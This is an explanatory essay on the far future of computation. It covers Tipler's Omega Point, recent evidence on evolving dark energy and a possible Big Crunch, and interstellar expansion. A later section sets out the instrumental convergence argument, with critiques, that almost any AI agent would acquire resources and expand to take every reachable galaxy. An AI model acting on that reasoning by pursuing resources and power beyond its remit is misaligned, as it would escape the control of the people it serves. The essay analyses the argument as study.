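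Whether our universe has a true cosmological constant is again in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has measured cosmic expansion by mapping millions of galaxies. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reports that the evidence for changing dark energy in DESI's first-year data weakened substantially when nearby supernovae were left out. The three-year data, combined with measurements of the background radiation, favour a change even without any supernovae. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either.

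There is evidence that dark energy has weakened recently, but this does not settle what it will do over the next 10⁵⁰ years. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes a possible future in which the density of dark energy falls almost to zero but stays positive, so matter dominates the universe again and the expansion slows without ever stopping. The temperature floor would then disappear and Dyson's hibernation plan could work, though the agent would still have to deal with breakdowns and limited memory.

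If the density falls below zero instead, the universe will eventually collapse. Dyson found that his approach fails in that case. The background radiation heats up as the universe contracts, so an agent would have to think ever faster at ever higher temperatures. By his formulas, an agent that stays close to the background temperature would need infinite energy for only a finite amount of thought before the end.

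## Tipler's Omega Point and the return of a possible collapse

Dyson's plan of thinking ever more slowly would fail in a collapsing universe. The American physicist Frank Tipler argued that an agent there could instead think faster and faster as the end approached, fitting infinitely many thoughts into the finite time left. Tipler called this end state the Omega Point.

Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that evolution had wrapped the Earth in a layer of thought, which would grow denser and more unified until it converged on a single point at the end of time. He expected this point to escape heat death because he believed mental energy does not obey the law of entropy. Tipler kept the idea of convergence but dropped this exemption from thermodynamics. Ćirković counts Teilhard's posthumous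 book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, as a strong influence on Tipler, but does not class it as physics.

### Infinite computation in a finite time

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, defines life as information processing that natural selection preserves, and a person as a program that could pass for human in conversation. The physics therefore applies to machines as directly as to organisms. For life to continue forever, he requires that processing go on until the end of time, that the total amount processed be infinite, and that the amount of stored information grow without limit. He includes the last condition because finite memory would lead to endless repetition, which he considers morally repugnant or meaningless.

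None of these conditions mentions the time on a clock. Suppose that an agent has time t left before the end and processes k/t steps per second. Between one second before the end and some later moment ε, it completes

∫ (k/t) dt = k ln(1/ε)

steps, a number that grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The agent completes 2.3k steps while the time left falls from one second to a tenth of a second, another 2.3k while it falls to a hundredth, and so on forever.

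A slower increase would not be enough. At a rate of k/√t, the agent would complete only 2k steps in the last second. This problem arises in Dyson's calculation for a collapsing universe, which tied the speed of thought to the temperature of the background radiation. That temperature rises as 1/√t if the universe is full of radiation and shrinks equally in all directions.

Heat also increases the energy needed for each step. Tipler requires the integral of P/T over the remaining time t to be infinite, where P is the agent's power and T the temperature. If T rises as 1/√t, the power must rise at least as fast as t^(−3/2). The total energy used then has no limit, whereas Dyson's agent could live on a finite store.

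Tipler proposed getting this energy from uneven collapse. Most closed universes, whose space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, shrink at different rates in different directions. In one standard solution of Einstein's equations, two directions shrink as t^(2/3) while the third stretches as t^(−1/3), where t is the time left before the collapse ends. As t falls from one second to a millionth of a second, the first two directions shrink by a factor of 10,000 and the third grows by a factor of 100. Radiation travelling freely along a shrinking direction becomes 10,000 times hotter, and radiation along the stretching direction becomes 100 times colder. An engine could run on this temperature difference, as Barrow and Hervik later proposed for an expanding universe.

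The energy ultimately comes from gravity. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, relies on the physicist Roger Penrose's result that the total energy of a closed universe is zero, because negative gravitational energy balances all the positive energy. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy must rise to match.

A rough calculation shows why the unevenness matters. The energy density associated with uneven collapse rises as 1/t², while the volume in the example above falls in proportion to t, so the total energy rises as 1/t. In *Genesis*, Tipler uses a bound discovered by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein to derive an upper limit on processing speed that is proportional to energy, at about 3.9 × 10⁵¹ bits per second for each kilogram of mass. This limit would also rise as 1/t, just fast enough to allow an infinite number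 of processing steps. In an even collapse, the energy of the radiation rises only as 1/√t, so the limit allows only a finite number. The infinite result is a ceiling, and it assumes that the agent could turn the energy of the distortion into useful work.

The physicist David Deutsch (1997) described what the final collapse would be like in a chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, and Tipler reposted the chapter as *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT*. Space would stretch and squash along one axis and then another, oscillating infinitely many times before the end. The forces would tear atoms apart, so the agent would have to build its computers from elementary particles and gravity. Nobody knows whether suitable states of matter exist, because that depends on a quantum theory of gravity, which is still incomplete.

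### Steering the collapse

An agent spread across the universe must also keep its parts in contact. In the simplest closed universe, one evenly filled with matter, light has just enough time to travel around once between the Big Bang and the Big Crunch, the final state of infinite density. Event horizons form during the collapse, so any two separate places eventually lose contact, however close together they are.

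Tipler therefore needs one of the rare closed universes that have no event horizons. In Penrose's description of the edge of spacetime, two histories end at the same point if they can exchange signals until the end. Without horizons, all histories end at a single point, which is the Omega Point in its strict sense.

In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, Tipler cites a proof that the starting conditions that lead to a single final point have measure zero, which means that a universe chosen at random would have no chance of reaching one. He also cites Barrow's finding that the collapse is chaotic, so small disturbances grow. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argues that intelligent beings could use these instabilities to move matter on the largest scales, nudging the collapse so that light could circle the universe in one direction,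 then in another, infinitely many times.

Chaos also magnifies mistakes, and Deutsch notes that a small deviation from the right shape would quickly grow until computation stopped. The agent would therefore have to correct the collapse throughout space and improve its technology infinitely many times. As with the alarm clocks in Dyson's plan, each correction would have to be less likely to fail than the last, and Tipler's agent would have less time for each one.

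### Why the agent would expand, and what does not follow

The need to steer the collapse gives an agent an unusual reason to expand, because it would have to act everywhere in the universe and could not settle for a share of it. "Mere survival dictates expansion," Tipler wrote in 1989. In Deutsch's timetable, the agent's ancestors must control or leave the Sun within about five billion years, then colonise the Galaxy, the local cluster and finally the whole universe. They must also avoid using up each region's resources before they have developed the technology for the next stage.

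In 2007 Tipler added a more general argument that every species eventually has to leave its planet because its star will die, and that once it starts to spread, nothing but the speed of light can stop it. He claimed that no government could enforce a limit across a galaxy or would have reason to, since a permanent limit on converting matter into energy would condemn life to extinction. He compared intelligent life to a horde of locusts that would devour all the matter within its reach.

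This reasoning depends on the agent's goal as well as the physics. Tipler assumed that evolved species want above all to survive. A machine might want to survive only as a means to something else, and if the value it could achieve were bounded, a finite amount of computation before the crunch could secure almost all of it. Such an agent would have little reason to take over the universe to gain the infinite computation that remained. The case for total expansion is strongest for an agent that values every additional thought equally, or one that wants to exist forever as an end in itself.

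Tipler also claimed that the Omega Point would be all-knowing and all-powerful, identified it with God, and predicted that it would resurrect the dead as computer emulations. These claims need further assumptions. Resurrection, for example, requires that a later copy of a person be the same person, that the agent have enough information or computing power to make the copy, and that it want to do so. Tipler left that decision to the Omega Point. An agent could reject all these claims and still have the same reason to steer the collapse. Deutsch said that Tipler's exaggerated claims had led most scientists and philosophers to overlook a valuable idea.

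### From a possibility to a law of nature

Tipler later argued that the laws of physics require an Omega Point. He started from Stephen Hawking's calculation that black holes slowly evaporate and destroy the information that fell into them. This would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that a complete description of the present must determine the past. Tipler concluded that the universe must collapse before any black hole can finish evaporating. He then argued that event horizons near the end would force the universe's entropy to fall, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. He reasoned that the horizons must therefore disappear, and that because only intelligent beings could remove them, such beings must survive to the end.

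The argument is weakest at its first step. Many physicists believe that the information escapes as a black hole evaporates, and calculations since 2019 have reproduced the pattern of entropy expected if it does. Tipler objected that all rival solutions require new laws of physics and his does not. But his solution relies on general relativity and quantum mechanics in conditions where neither theory is known to be reliable, and he uses them to infer that engineers will exist billions of years from now.

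Deutsch reached a similar conclusion from computer science. He took it as a law of nature that a universal computer, able to simulate any physically possible environment, can exist. Such a machine would need unlimited memory and steps. Deutsch thought that only an Omega Point universe could provide them, and inferred that ours must be one. He answered the objection that nobody has tested computers anywhere near such limits by arguing that science should take its best explanations seriously until better ones appear. He left open whether the law requires a universal computer in every universe or only in some.

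Deutsch changed his mind after astronomers found that the universe's expansion was accelerating. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he wrote that observation had ruled out Omega Point models, and suggested that a civilisation might instead use dark energy to power endless, ever slower computation. If his original inference had been sound, this evidence would also have refuted his law of computation. He instead kept the law and looked for another source of energy, which shows that the law constrained the shape of the universe very little.

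### The predictions

Unlike most proposals about the far future, Tipler's included testable predictions. In a 1989 paper, he predicted that the universe is closed and that the number of possible particle states keeps rising with energy, but no faster than the energy squared. In his 1994 book, he added figures for the mass of the then-undiscovered Higgs boson and for the Hubble constant, the universe's current expansion rate.

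| Prediction | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Higgs boson has a mass of about 220 GeV | 125 GeV | Wrong |
| The Hubble constant is at most about 45 km/s per megaparsec | About 67 to 73, depending on the method | Wrong |
| Space is closed, with a radius of 1 to 10 million megaparsecs | No curvature found so far | Not yet testable at this size |
| Particle states multiply no faster than the energy squared | No experiment reaches the relevant energies | Untested |

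A low Hubble constant would have removed a serious difficulty for a closed universe made only of matter, which is that it would be younger than the oldest stars. The age of such a universe is less than two-thirds of the inverse of the Hubble constant. That limit is 14.5 billion years for a constant of 45 km/s/Mpc, but only 9.7 billion years for 67 km/s/Mpc, which is too short for the oldest stars. Dark energy resolves the conflict by making the universe older for a given rate of expansion, but it also removes the main reason to expect a collapse.

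The prediction that space is closed has not been ruled out, partly because it is hard to test. At the smallest radius Tipler gave, the universe's density would differ from the value for flat space by only about two parts in 100,000. Current measurements are uncertain by roughly one part in a thousand.

### Limits on information and the Planck scale

The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule raised a more technical objection in 1992. Bekenstein's work also leads to a limit on how much information a region can hold, and this limit is proportional to the region's surface area. Ellis and Coule argued that the limit applies to a closed universe as it shrinks, so the agent's memory would fall to zero along with the area.

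Tipler gives a good reply in *Genesis*. The entropy of the background radiation stays roughly constant as the universe contracts, while the area limit falls. If the limit applied to the whole universe, the radiation would exceed it at energies of about 50,000 GeV per particle, or only 1,000 to 3,000 GeV in the larger universes he preferred. The Large Hadron Collider produces collisions above the lower figures, and nothing suggests that the second law fails there. The usual derivation of the area limit also assumes empty space outside the region, which a closed universe does not have.

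Tipler used another form of Bekenstein's bound, in which the maximum information is proportional to energy times radius. This form does not guarantee unlimited memory, because in an even collapse the energy of radiation rises as fast as the radius shrinks, and the maximum stays the same. The agent could keep expanding its memory only if it continually drew extra energy from an uneven collapse and found some way to store information in that energy.

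Known physics may stop applying before the agent gets very far. At the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds before the end, quantum effects should become so strong that ordinary ideas of space and time no longer work. Suppose an agent's speed rises as 1/t, where t is the time left before the crunch, from ten billion years before the crunch until the Planck time. It would complete only about 140 times as many steps as it would have at its original speed. Any further steps, including an infinite number of them, would depend on unknown physics.

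In *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation*, Tipler (1992) argued that quantum gravity would let life grow more complex without limit, even at scales below the Planck length, which is often treated as the smallest distance. His argument requires a particular assumption about the quantum state of the universe. Nobody can say whether he was right without a tested theory of quantum gravity.

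Ellis was harsher about the 1994 book, calling it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a *Nature* review entitled "Piety in the Sky". The philosopher Graham Oppy described the review as extremely savage in *Colonising the Galaxies*. Ćirković, who takes the physics of the far future seriously, found the book's religious interpretations "mostly just funny or absurd". The charge of pseudoscience fits the book's move from cosmology to heaven better than it fits the original proposal, which made predictions that turned out to be wrong.

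### Acceleration, and a plan to cancel it

*The Beginning and the End* notes that the discovery of acceleration in 1998 was a serious blow to the theory, because a universe that expands forever has no final collapse to steer. In an interview, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler says he had foreseen a period of acceleration, and that his main mistake was expecting it to happen while the universe was contracting.

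Tipler's answer was that life would switch off the acceleration. In the Standard Model of particle physics, the Higgs field fills space and gives particles their mass. Tipler calculates that its energy acts like an enormous negative cosmological constant, and he supposes that a positive constant would cancel it exactly if the field were in its lowest energy state. But the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and he argues that this excess keeps the field slightly above that state. The small remainder would be what we observe as dark energy.

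If that were right, an agent could end the acceleration by destroying matter. Tipler predicts that our descendants will learn to reverse the process that created matter in the early universe and turn all of its mass into energy, whereas hydrogen fusion converts only 0.7 per cent. As they used up matter for power, the Higgs field would settle, the acceleration would stop, and a closed universe would eventually collapse.

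Physicists have not adopted this account of dark energy. The process Tipler wants to reverse is also very rare today because it involves quantum tunnelling, which is suppressed by a factor of around 10¹⁶⁰ in a cold universe, according to the standard calculation. An agent might get around this by heating matter to more than 10¹⁵ kelvin, but nobody knows how to do this on a useful scale.

Even if it worked, no agent could do it alone, because matter would have to disappear everywhere, including beyond the agent's event horizon. Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region the size of the observable universe, and that all of them will do the same. An agent would have to use up all its matter without being able to check that these distant species existed. If they did not, the expansion would continue and the agent would have nothing left for the colder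 future.

### Is dark energy changing?

If the acceleration of the universe's expansion ended by itself, an agent would not have to cancel it. The evidence for this possibility comes mostly from two kinds of distance measurement. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart, and astronomers use this distance as a ruler. They also use type Ia supernovae, exploding stars with nearly the same intrinsic brightness, which look fainter the further away they are.

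In March 2025, the DESI team published distance measurements from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with data from the cosmic microwave background, they fit changing dark energy better than a cosmological constant, at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch that large about once in 500 tries. Adding supernovae changed the figure to 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues the team used. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

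The highest figure, 4.2 sigma, came from supernovae observed by the Dark Energy Survey (DES), a separate project using a telescope in Chile. Late in 2025, members of that survey corrected the brightness scale for some 1,800 supernovae, which lowered the figure to 3.2 sigma. The remaining evidence still leans towards a change.

Son, Lee and colleagues argued for a far larger effect in November 2025. They reported that supernovae from younger stars are fainter even after standard corrections. Distant supernovae come from younger stars on average, so they would seem farther away than they are. With their correction, the evidence against a cosmological constant exceeds 9 sigma, and the expansion is already slowing. Other supernova teams already adjust for the mass of each host galaxy, which is partly related to the age of its stars. The dispute is over how much of the age effect remains after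 that adjustment.

The results of the Dark Energy Survey's final combined analysis, released in January 2026, do not quite match the standard model either. But measurements of the past cannot show whether dark energy will level off, fade to nothing or become negative. *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* made this point in 2003 by showing that many models of dark energy would fit the data equally well with a small negative cosmological constant added, even though each modified universe eventually collapses.

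### A crunch in 20 billion years

In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) calculate when the collapse would happen in one such model. They combine a negative cosmological constant with a field made of axions, hypothetical particles of extremely low mass. In this model, the expansion of space acted like friction for billions of years and kept the field almost unchanged, so its energy stayed nearly constant and made the expansion accelerate. The field has now begun to change. As it loses energy, the negative constant dominates and makes the universe collapse.

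In the best fit, the field today contributes 2.33 times the energy density of a flat universe and the constant contributes −1.61. Together they give the 0.72 that astronomers observe as dark energy. The expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances are 1.69 times as large as now. The universe then collapses faster than it expanded and reaches the Big Crunch about 20 billion years from now, when it is 33.3 billion years old.

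The date is much less certain than those figures suggest. Luu and colleagues also calculated the lifespan from the average values of their fit and got 40.3 billion years. The data are also consistent with a constant of zero, in which case the expansion would slow down forever, as Dyson's plan requires. They found a separate acceptable fit with a positive constant close to the standard value, although the fit with a negative constant matched the DES data better. Their case for focusing on a negative constant also depends partly on the 4.2 sigma result that the later recalibration weakened.

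Earlier limits on how soon the universe could collapse depended just as much on the model. In 2006, Vaas reported that measurements had ruled out a collapse for at least 25 billion years, but the new best estimate is earlier than that.

### Why a crunch is not an Omega Point

A collapse in 20 billion years would come far too soon for Tipler's scenario, in which the agent has to spread through all of space before it can steer the collapse. In the best-fit model, a light signal sent today would cover roughly 15 billion light years, measured in today's distances, before the end. If space is closed at all, measurements of its curvature put the far side at least several hundred billion light years away. In Tipler's smallest universe, it would be about 10 trillion light years away. Unless other agents had already settled the rest of space, most of the universe would collapse without any steering.

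Space also may not be closed. Luu and colleagues assume that it is flat, and a negative cosmological constant makes even an infinite universe collapse. In an infinite universe, no agent could reach everywhere, and light could not circle around to keep all regions in causal contact. Tipler ruled out universes with a negative constant in one of his 2001 papers, but left the argument for a later publication.

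The axion field is another obstacle. Near the end, most of its energy is kinetic. The physicists Vladimir Belinskii and Isaac Khalatnikov showed in the 1970s that a collapsing universe with this kind of field oscillates only a finite number of times, then shrinks in every direction until the end, but Tipler's method of removing horizons needs infinitely many oscillations. Vaas doubts that an agent could solve this by manipulating dark energy, because if dark energy is a uniform property of space, nobody can gather it in one place like matter.

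Luu and colleagues think that without steering, the universe would plausibly end in giant black holes as the collapse squeezed matter together. The black holes' horizons would separate the agent's parts and stop its computation after a finite number of steps.

### Planning for a deadline

An agent that expected an ordinary crunch would have to give up on endless thought and make the most of the time available. Saving energy for a colder era would gain it very little. In the best-fit model, the background radiation cools only from 2.7 to about 1.6 kelvin before it warms again, so the minimum energy for erasing a bit would fall by about 40 per cent. In a universe that expands forever, it would fall by a factor of 10³⁰.

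Power would become the agent's main constraint, because it could easily run out of time before it ran out of fuel. A small star that can shine for ten trillion years would use only 0.2 per cent of its lifetime's fuel in 20 billion years. The agent would do better to take such stars apart and release their energy faster, perhaps by feeding the matter to black holes. It would also have less use for slow, nearly reversible computers. Machines that last 10⁶⁵ years would be pointless, unless the agent hoped to escape into another universe.

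Distant galaxies would lose value too, because the agent would have less time to use them. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy 8 billion light years away would arrive at about the time the expansion stopped, with some 8 billion years left to work. If the agent needed the results back home, it could use only galaxies within about 7 billion light years, and those near that limit would leave almost no time for computing.

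An agent unsure about the crunch would not have to commit now. It could save most of its fuel while it measured dark energy, and it would see the expansion slowing long before it stopped. In the best-fit model, it would then still have about 8 billion years to use the saved fuel, and the background would be colder than today for most of that time. It would only need to have built machines that could use the fuel quickly enough.

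The agent could not delay collecting matter in the same way. The furthest galaxy that a signal sent today could reach is about 15 billion light years away if the universe collapses on this schedule, and 16.5 billion if it expands forever. In both cases, this distance shrinks every year the agent waits.

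## Expanding near the speed of light before galaxies recede

Whether an agent would hurry to collect distant galaxies depends on its goal. Several writers on AI argue that almost any goal would give it enough reason to, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything.

### Why most goals make more matter useful

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. He expected these tendencies in every system whose designers had not explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will pursue them. For matter and energy, the argument goes as follows:

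1. The agent picks whichever action best serves its final goal.
2. With mature technology, extra matter and free energy can serve almost any final goal at least a little.
3. Extra matter is very cheap, because one successful self-replicating probe can start the settlement of everything within reach.
4. Expansion brings no other cost or danger that outweighs the benefit.
5. The agent will therefore expand until it can reach nothing more.

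The argument works best for goals that an agent can always advance with more resources, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Bostrom also applies it to goals that seem modest. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's future and defences that protect it. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could keep using new resources to check that it had made 32.

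The paperclip example works only if expansion has no downside for the agent, a condition Bostrom states. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent has miscounted, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth. After ten checks, further checking can raise its chance of success by at most 10⁻¹⁶. If sending out probes carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of creating something that came back and destroyed the paperclips, the agent would do better not to send them. If a goal has an upper limit, the case for expansion can therefore depend on risks too small for anyone to estimate.

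Impatience can also stop an agent from expanding, because the agent spends resources on each probe long before the probe arrives. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future would always find the next probe worthwhile, since it also discounts the resources that future launches will use. But this does not remove the delay between each launch and arrival. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so at a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, its value falls by a factor of about 10¹¹. It would still be worth several stars, which is far more than a probe. At 0.01 per cent a year, the factor is about 10¹⁰⁹, and no probe would be worth launching.

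A few goals give an agent a direct reason not to expand. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the early arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to express them mathematically. Later attempts have had mixed results. In the 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but found no separate tendency to acquire resources.

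In the 2025 paper *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney concluded that the thesis has some truth but may predict little, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't say which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney thought the thesis would be more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A superintelligent agent alone in its part of the universe would be one such agent. With a galaxy's free energy, it could do everything it could do with one star's, and much more.

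The criticism therefore narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. A patient agent without rivals has a strong reason to expand if it can always achieve more of its goal with more resources. Whether other agents would expand depends on how many resources expansion takes and how safe it is.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated the resources needed to settle every galaxy within reach. They assumed engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task people can perform.

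Their plan starts with machines dismantling the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and supply power. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The machines use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space, where they take five years to make it into new collectors. These beam power back, which speeds up the mining. Because growth is exponential, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years.

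The payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself, and anything else it needs, from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with far more conservative technology.

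Fixed launchers, such as long rows of electromagnets, accelerate the probes, so each one has to carry fuel only for stopping. This is still a great deal of fuel. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass when it stops from speed v is

m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/u) artanh(v/c)]

Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed of a nuclear fission rocket at about 4 per cent of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, such a rocket would have to start about a million times heavier than its payload. To stop from 99 per cent, it would have to start heavier than Jupiter. An antimatter rocket, with an exhaust speed of 57 per cent of the speed of light, could stop from 99 per cent if it started about 107 times heavier than its payload.

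Dust is the other danger, because at 99 per cent of the speed of light a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive an impact of that energy but nothing larger, and that it folds up to expose only one square centimetre. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance. They estimate about 31 for each of the farthest galaxies and plan for 40.

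| Launch speed | Rocket used for stopping | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Distance reached, in billions of light years | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 40 | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

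The times assume the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that. With 500-tonne replicators, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still brief compared with flights lasting billions of years. The galaxy counts include only bright galaxies. Ord uses a higher density, which would put about 9 billion galaxies in the largest region.

The antimatter figure assumes that the agent can manufacture antimatter without wasting energy. Even if the process wasted 99.9 per cent of the energy, collecting enough would take only about a week. The rocket figures are much more sensitive to their assumptions. If a fission rocket's exhaust were half as fast as assumed, the mass ratio would be squared, from a million to a trillion.

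Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust the weakest parts of their design. They warn that with ten times as much large dust, even leaving the Local Group could become difficult. Their own formula, however, implies that a relatively short flight of 300 million light years through that much dust would need only two or three probes, though the farthest galaxies would need about 10¹⁵ each.

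### How much more a faster probe can reach

Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much mass these probes could reach. They also gave figures for a single supercluster, a huge collection of galaxy groups and clusters.

| Region | Total mass in kilograms | Mass in stars, in kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 3.31 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.74 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Reached at 50% of light speed | 6.31 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.23 × 10⁴⁸ |
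| Reached at 80% | 4.19 × 10⁵¹ | 3.47 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Reached at 99% | 2.27 × 10⁵² | 1.88 × 10⁵⁰ |

Increasing the probes' speed from 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light multiplies the mass they can reach by 36, because the faster probes travel 3.3 times as far and the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius. Most of this mass is dark matter and thin gas, but the mass of stars within reach grows by the same factor. Even the slowest probes can reach about 1,900 times as much mass as the supercluster contains.

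Much of this advantage comes from assuming that each probe coasts all the way. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe, and Ord estimates that this can halve the distance it reaches. An agent could avoid most of the loss by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching new probes at full speed. The distance reached would then be proportional to the launch speed, and raising that speed from 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light would multiply the reachable mass by only about 8.

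Stopovers would therefore help slow probes most. At half the speed of light, they would extend the range from about 4 billion to 8 billion light years and put roughly eight times as much mass within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights because they think a zigzag route would take longer. But building a new launcher would take only decades or centuries, while a flight of 300 million light years at half the speed of light takes 600 million years. Stops close to a straight line would add little time, and the shorter flights would also reduce the danger from dust.

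### The cost of waiting

The present limit of 16.5 billion light years on how far a signal can reach shrinks by about one light year each year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or roughly one part in 5 billion of those now reachable. By Ord's figures, waiting 10 million years loses about 0.2 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light.

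A patient agent could therefore benefit from preparing for a very long time before expanding. If 10 million years of research made its probes 1 per cent faster, and they travelled with stopovers, the agent would gain about 3 per cent more matter from the extra speed and lose only 0.2 per cent by waiting.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had reached a similar conclusion from ethics. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars and that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a person takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, then every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom argued that safety still matters much more than speed, because a disaster that prevented settlement would lose all of these lives, while a delay loses only a small share. He calculated that reducing the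 risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ord's rate of loss makes the case for safety even stronger. An agent already almost certain to succeed could justify waiting about 50 million years to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. If its chance were only 50 per cent, raising it to 51 per cent would increase the expected result by 2 per cent and justify waiting about 100 million years.

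Bostrom's argument was about human lives, but it applies to any agent that adds up value across places and cares little about when that value occurs. It would not apply to an agent whose goal concerned particular things that might soon perish. Bostrom noted the same exception for utilitarians who care mainly about people who already exist, because they would have to balance safety against the chance that those people die before the benefits arrive.

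He also described suns heating empty rooms, with nobody using their energy. Starlight is only a small part of the energy in matter, so an agent with better ways to extract that energy would lose little from this waste. It would lose more from galaxies passing out of reach.

### Rivals and borders

All these calculations assume that nobody else is competing for the galaxies. Bostrom acknowledged that rivals complicate the case for expansion in ways nobody fully understands, and that an agent that starts late may find nothing left.

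*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how close rival civilisations might be. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at the same speed as others of its kind, visibly changes the space it takes, and lasts until another displaces it. In its model, new grabby civilisations arise only in unclaimed space. Each one expands as a sphere until it meets another, and a permanent border forms where they meet.

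One of the model's three parameters comes from the theory that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it becomes advanced. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them by time T grows as Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate, so doubling the time available raises the chance 64-fold. Most advanced life should then appear long after us, on planets that stay habitable far longer than Earth. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

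"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" sets the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by treating humanity's date as a typical time for one to begin. It infers from the absence of visible civilisations in our sky that they must expand at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is less than a hundredth of the 4.1 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach, so rivals would stop an agent's expansion long before it reached the cosmic event horizon. The estimate is fragile because it relies on the history of a single planet and assumes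 that humanity's date is typical of when such civilisations arise.

An agent loses more by waiting if it has rivals. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If one starts 10 million years late, the border moves 5 million light years closer to its home. By Ord's density of galaxies, a territory of 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 300 million light years, so it would lose about 5 per cent of its volume if its whole border moved in by that distance. A territory of 30 million galaxies would lose about 0.8 per cent, while an agent without rivals loses only 0.2 per cent over the same period. Even with rivals, waiting 2 to 13 million years would be justified if it improved safety by one percentage point, so safety would still matter far more than starting a few centuries earlier.

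The physicist S. Jay Olson had already developed a more general model. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) restates its central formula for the share of space that remains unclaimed at time t:

g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′]

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear per unit of volume at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them can fill by time t. The integral gives N, the average number of expanding spheres that would cover a randomly chosen place. If civilisations appear independently, the chance that none has reached that place is e⁻ᴺ. The estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of space is already taken corresponds to an N between about 0.5 and 0.7. Olson's model can also include competing strategies, delays before a civilisation fills a region, and the effects of civilisations' energy use on cosmic expansion.

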